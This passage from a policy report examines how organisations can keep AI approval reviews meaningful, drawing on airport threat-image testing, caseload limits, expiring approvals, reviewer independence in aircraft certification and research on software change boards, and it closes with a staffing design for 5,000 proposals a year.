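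City law also requires a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability to evaluate the risks of agencies' tools. The office was due by June 2026, and by July the city had budgeted for six positions but announced little else. Six people could re-examine a useful sample if they had a complete list to draw from, but they could not review every tool in detail.

The people who re-examine approvals should not work for the office that granted them, since each mistake they find reflects badly on that office. Gomez and colleagues propose an internal audit team that reports directly to the company's board and can bring in outside specialists. This team would have better access to confidential systems than an outside auditor but would still depend on the company for its budget. New York's experience suggests that the board should watch that budget closely, because skipping audits makes a fast track look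 cheaper but does not make it safer.

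## Rules that let review change or stop a deployment

Re-examining approvals can reveal that sorting has failed, but someone still needs the authority to hold a launch or withdraw an approval, and enough time to use it. Several rules can help provide that authority and time, but all of them cost money or cause delay, and staff can come to treat any of them as a formality.

### Seeded cases

Seeded cases show whether reviewers still notice serious flaws. Airports have long used a version called threat image projection. Software adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-rays of some passengers' bags, typically 1 to 4 percent of them. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the threat was fictitious. The software records every hit and miss, and EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold.

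Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analyzed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly 50 percent higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught 79 percent of the real items, a smaller share than of the projected ones. Scores on seeded cases are therefore better for comparing years than for estimating how many real dangers reviewers find.

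The measure also became less reliable over time. In the first half-year, 93 images per screener gave a reasonably reliable score, but in the last half-year it took 189, because average scores had risen so high that screeners hardly differed. Screeners may have become more skilled or just learned to recognize old images, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate nears 90 percent.

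Some images look fake, for example because a bomb lies at a different angle from everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found such flaws in about one image in six. They estimate that the miss rate would rise from 11.7 to 12.8 percent without these clues, so the flaws distort the measure only slightly.

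Seeded cases may also make people better at finding real problems, but this is less certain. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students searching for a rare letter missed it less often when the researchers scattered extra examples through the task. The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the examples. An AI office whose seeded cases all involve missing privacy notices may therefore get better only at finding those.

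Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested whether seeded cases could replace a second reader. Volunteers searched simplified images for targets, either in pairs or alone with many seeded images added, so that the workload stayed the same. Seeding did not clearly improve the volunteers' ability to tell targets from harmless shapes. In the more realistic of two experiments, it raised both correct detections and false alarms. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Their groups were small, but the result is a good reason not to replace a second reviewer with seeded cases.

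US airports have had trouble keeping such tests running and secret. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) reports that nearly 14 percent of airports sent no projection results to the national database in fiscal year 2013. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had switched the function off on some new X-ray machines because of software problems. Local staff also ran covert tests, but when a contractor repeated them at 40 airports, screeners did worse, and TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. One small airport struggled to find testers whom its screeners would not recognize. Someone outside the review office should therefore write and insert an AI program's seeded cases.

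*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, recommends inserting artificial failures and replays of near misses among the actions that people approve. For replays, it suggests first having people judge the case with ample time, then comparing their judgment with what reviewers catch under a normal workload. The difference would show how many problems reviewers miss because of the workload.

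Realistic seeded cases take skill to write and hours to review. An AI office also handles far fewer cases than an airport. A reviewer who completes 25 full reviews a year will never see 100 seeded cases, so the office should measure its overall catch rate rather than rank individuals. If its reviewers catch 40 of 50 seeded cases, the true catch rate for similar cases is probably between 67 and 89 percent.

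### Limits on each reviewer's caseload

A limit on cases per reviewer addresses the problem of reviews getting shorter as the queue gets longer. Reid and colleagues propose a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, set separately for each risk tier and time period. If the load exceeds the limit, the organization has to slow the system down, pause low-priority AI agents or add reviewers. They also recommend tracking how long cases have been in the queue, approvals per hour, time spent on each case, and how often reviewers escalate or override a decision.

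This guidance was written for people who approve agents' actions, but it suits proposal review equally well. The important part is what happens to proposals that nobody has read by the deadline. If they are approved automatically, a growing backlog weakens scrutiny. If they wait, the backlog delays launches, which gives managers a reason to hire reviewers.

Reid and colleagues do not say what load is sustainable. An office could find out by giving reviewers similar seeded cases at different workloads and seeing where detection drops. There is already strong evidence that overloaded offices skip work, as New York's building auditors did.

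The limit delays useful systems as well as dangerous ones. A manager under pressure can defeat it by raising it for one busy month and leaving it there, or by sending more proposals down the fast track. The head of the office should not be able to make either change alone. Reid and colleagues add that reviewers need the power to stop an agent, withdraw its access and reverse its actions. Without that power, even a reviewer with plenty of time can do little except approve.

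### Approvals that expire or reopen

An approval covers the system that reviewers examined. If the benefits agency's summarizer later gets a new model, new data, wider permissions or a different purpose, the approval should stop applying until someone checks the change.

Some of these triggers can work automatically. The approval can record the model version, data sources and permissions, and software can compare that record with the running system each night. A summarizer that gains permission to reorder the claims queue would then lose its approval without anyone first having to decide whether the change was "significant". Changes of purpose are harder to detect because the software may stay the same, so the office also needs expiry dates and occasional conversations with users.

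Reid and colleagues recommend a much faster version for AI agents, in which an agent confirms at every privileged action that it still has authority, especially after a handoff, a delay or a change of context. This prevents the agent from using permission given for one task to do another.

A sensible approval would have separate expiry dates for different kinds of evidence, with model tests expiring first. Gomez and colleagues judge that evidence about logging and access controls lasts longer, and that evidence about who can make decisions lasts longest. Both this ranking and the case for expiry dates rest on judgment rather than measurement.

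Renewals add up even if the number of new proposals stays flat. An agency that approves 200 high-tier uses a year, keeps each in use for three years and renews them annually will eventually have 400 renewals a year. Staff who face hundreds of nearly identical renewals will be tempted to change the date and sign. The office can reduce that risk by renewing unchanged low-tier uses automatically and asking for fresh test results as well as a signature on the rest.

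### Published reasons for moving to a lower tier

When a use moves to a lower tier, it can lose most of its safeguards at once. Das and colleagues recommend a public explanation whenever a federal use moves into or out of the top tier. The explanation should state the old and new categories, the office responsible, the evidence considered, and whether the system, the criteria or only the record changed.

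That last item would be especially useful because it would let readers tell whether a chatbot had lost access to claimants' records or somebody had only rewritten its description. Das and colleagues also want each use to keep a permanent identifier and each release to preserve the earlier answers, so that outsiders can follow a system from year to year.

The entry for Hurricane Score, a Department of Homeland Security tool, shows why earlier years' answers matter. The department acknowledged that an inaccurate score could lead to stricter or more lenient requirements for a person. In 2024 it reported an established way to contest outcomes, but in 2025 it reported that the law ruled out an appeal, and it no longer mentioned bias as a source of error. It explained neither change. The department retired the tool in 2026.

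Agencies can write an explanation quickly if they have done the analysis, though they may need to withhold details about security or investigations. The bigger danger is boilerplate, such as the single sentence the Justice Department used to explain 32 ratings. If agencies must publish their reasons, someone therefore needs the power to reject bad ones. A simple rule would return a use to the higher tier if its explanation would fit a different system equally well.

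### Reviewers who do not answer to the launch team

A reviewer whose manager wants to launch soon has an incentive to call a problem minor. Barkett and colleagues recommend that safety staff report through a separate line and have the authority to delay or halt a deployment, without being overridden by the managers responsible for the launch. The researchers also want safety staff to put objections in writing, get written answers, and be able to take a dispute to someone outside the launch team's chain of command.

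Requiring written answers to objections makes it harder to wear a reviewer down in a meeting. If a reviewer writes that nobody has tested the benefits chatbot in Spanish, the team must run the test, change the plan or explain why the gap is acceptable. Merely noting the concern should not count as an answer. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can stop a launch voluntarily, but reviewers' independence matters most when the company's leaders would rather proceed.

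Aircraft certification is the best test case for independence imposed by law. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers still employ many of the people who certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf, but the agency must now approve new ones at makers of large airliners. Supervisors who interfere with their work can face civil penalties. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about systems that can operate safety-critical flight functions without direct crew input.

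The act also created an expert panel, which reported in February 2024. The panel found that Boeing's reorganization had reduced managers' opportunities to interfere with these employees or retaliate against them, but that managers could still affect their pay and furlough rankings. It also found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other staff over safety culture. An AI company could leave its reviewers open to similar pressure by giving them a separate office but letting product managers influence their bonuses.

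Changing who approves designs also does not address other failures. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not reinstalled four bolts. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, blamed Boeing's training and oversight of its factory. It also found that the FAA's surveillance and audits were ineffective.

Internal auditors, who report to the board and do not approve launches, can check whether reviewers are really independent. Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of models, of surrounding systems such as monitoring, and of governance. Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists and can delay releases. Governance audits are cheaper and cause little delay, but they could miss a dangerous model in a well-run company.

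The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires signatories to assign responsibility for checking their risk management and to report the results to a governing body such as the board. But a board can receive these reports without ever questioning them. Auditors should therefore report specific cases, including every launch that went ahead over a reviewer's objection.

### When more gates do harm

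Research on software releases gives good reason not to require outside approval for every change. Many companies send changes to a change advisory board, a group that approves updates before they go live. *Streamlining change approval*, from the DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA) program, reports that approval by people outside the team was associated with worse software delivery. The program found no evidence that a more formal outside process was associated with fewer failed changes.

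In *Accelerate*, Forsgren, Humble and Kim also found that outside approval was correlated with slower releases and slower recovery from failures, but not with the share of changes that failed. They concluded that it was "worse than having no change approval process at all". According to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, organizations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers.

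DORA suggests, plausibly, that when approval takes weeks, teams save up their changes and release them together, and that a large release is harder to check and repair than a small one. An AI team facing a six-week review might likewise combine a new model, a new data source and wider permissions in one proposal.

The evidence is weaker than the book's conclusion. It comes from surveys of a non-random sample of software workers, who described their own organizations at one point in time. Some companies may have added approval boards because their systems were already failing. DORA also counts release speed and frequency as performance, so a process that causes delay lowers the score even if it does no other harm. Unlike a failed software change, which usually shows up as an outage within hours, a biased claims tool can run for years without anyone noticing.

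*Implementing technology change* (2021), by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, used financial firms' own records to analyze more than a million software changes they made in 2019. Approval boards passed over 90 percent of the major changes the regulator reviewed, and the boards at some firms had never rejected one, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* reports that the regulator suggested the boards worked more like "flight control", coordinating changes without testing whether they were safe.

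A high approval rate does not prove that a board is useless, since a review reported by the law firm Pinsent Masons found that only 3.8 percent of major changes caused an incident. According to Regulation Tomorrow, a legal blog, the same review found higher success rates at firms whose governance arrangements had been in place longer. Forrester's *The New Change Management* describes a separate survey in which effective change management was associated with more reliable systems, but sending every change to a board regardless of risk was not.

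DORA recommends replacing most outside approval with automated tests and peer review, in which a colleague checks each change. Both would help AI programs, but an outside reviewer finds different problems.

| Check | Likely to find | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Mistakes that only someone who knows the system would notice | Problems the whole team has a reason to overlook |
| Automated tests | Known faults, each time the system changes | Harms for which nobody wrote a test |
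| Outside reviewer | Doubts about the system's purpose and the people it affects | Technical details unfamiliar to the reviewer |

A team that corrects a spelling error in its chatbot should not have to wait for a committee. Peer review and tests should cover frequent technical changes, and outside reviewers should handle new purposes, wider permissions and effects on new groups of people. DORA also keeps a role for boards in decisions that weigh speed against business risk.

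### A design for 5,000 proposals a year

A hypothetical organization receives 5,000 AI proposals a year, 250 of them high-risk. Someone outside the project team spends 15 minutes comparing each proposal's questionnaire with a plain description of the project. Together, the questionnaire and this check catch 90 percent of the high-risk uses and wrongly flag 10 percent of the others. As a result, 700 proposals go to full review and 4,300 go to the fast track, including 25 high-risk ones that should get full review.

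The organization adds 100 seeded questionnaires and 50 seeded full proposals. Each reviewer has about 1,500 hours a year for casework after leave, training and meetings.

| Reviewers' work | Cases a year | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking tier ratings | 5,100 | 0.25 | 1,275 |
| Full reviews | 750 | 40 | 30,000 |
| Expired or reopened approvals | 1,000 | 8 | 8,000 |
| Total | | | 39,275 |

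Thirty reviewers would have 45,000 hours, which leaves some slack for busy weeks. If full reviews averaged 20 hours instead of 40, about 19 reviewers would be enough. Three auditors who report to the board would write the seeded cases and re-examine 430 random fast-track approvals. At four hours per approval, the re-examination would take 1,720 hours, and the sample would have about a 93 percent chance of including at least one of the 25 missed uses. The staff of 33 is expensive, but 40-hour reviews of all 5,000 proposals would take more than 130 people.

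Each reviewer takes at most 28 full reviews a year and three at a time. At that limit, the office can handle 790 real cases a year, about 13 percent more than it expects. If proposals doubled and nobody hired more reviewers, 610 cases would still be waiting at the end of the year. Without the limit, the office could clear them all by cutting each review from 40 hours to about 24, and its turnaround figures would still look fine. Only the board can raise the limit or loosen the sorting rules.

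A reviewer can hold any launch for ten working days by filing a written objection. If the team's answer does not settle it, an executive with no stake in the launch decides in writing, and the auditors report the decision to the board. High-tier approvals expire after a year, and any approval reopens if the system's model, data, permissions or purpose changes. The organization publishes a specific reason each time a use moves to a lower tier, along with these measures every quarter:

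| Published measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Seeded cases caught, in sorting and in full review | A clear fall, or a near-perfect score year after year |
| Random sample: files completed and missed high-risk uses found | Unfinished files, or more missed uses |
| Median hours per full review | A fall as volume rises |
| Age of the oldest waiting case | Steady growth |
| Moves to a lower tier, with reasons | The same sentence for different systems |
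| Plans changed, delayed or refused, and objections overruled | No changes for months, or frequent overruling |

The board also decides in advance which results will require a response. If reviewers catch fewer than 35 of the year's 50 seeded proposals, each reviewer's limit falls from 28 full reviews to 22. It stays there until the auditors have found the cause and a new set of seeded cases shows that detection has recovered. A score below 35 would occur about 3 percent of the time if reviewers' true detection rate were 80 percent, and about 90 percent of the time if it had dropped to 60 percent.
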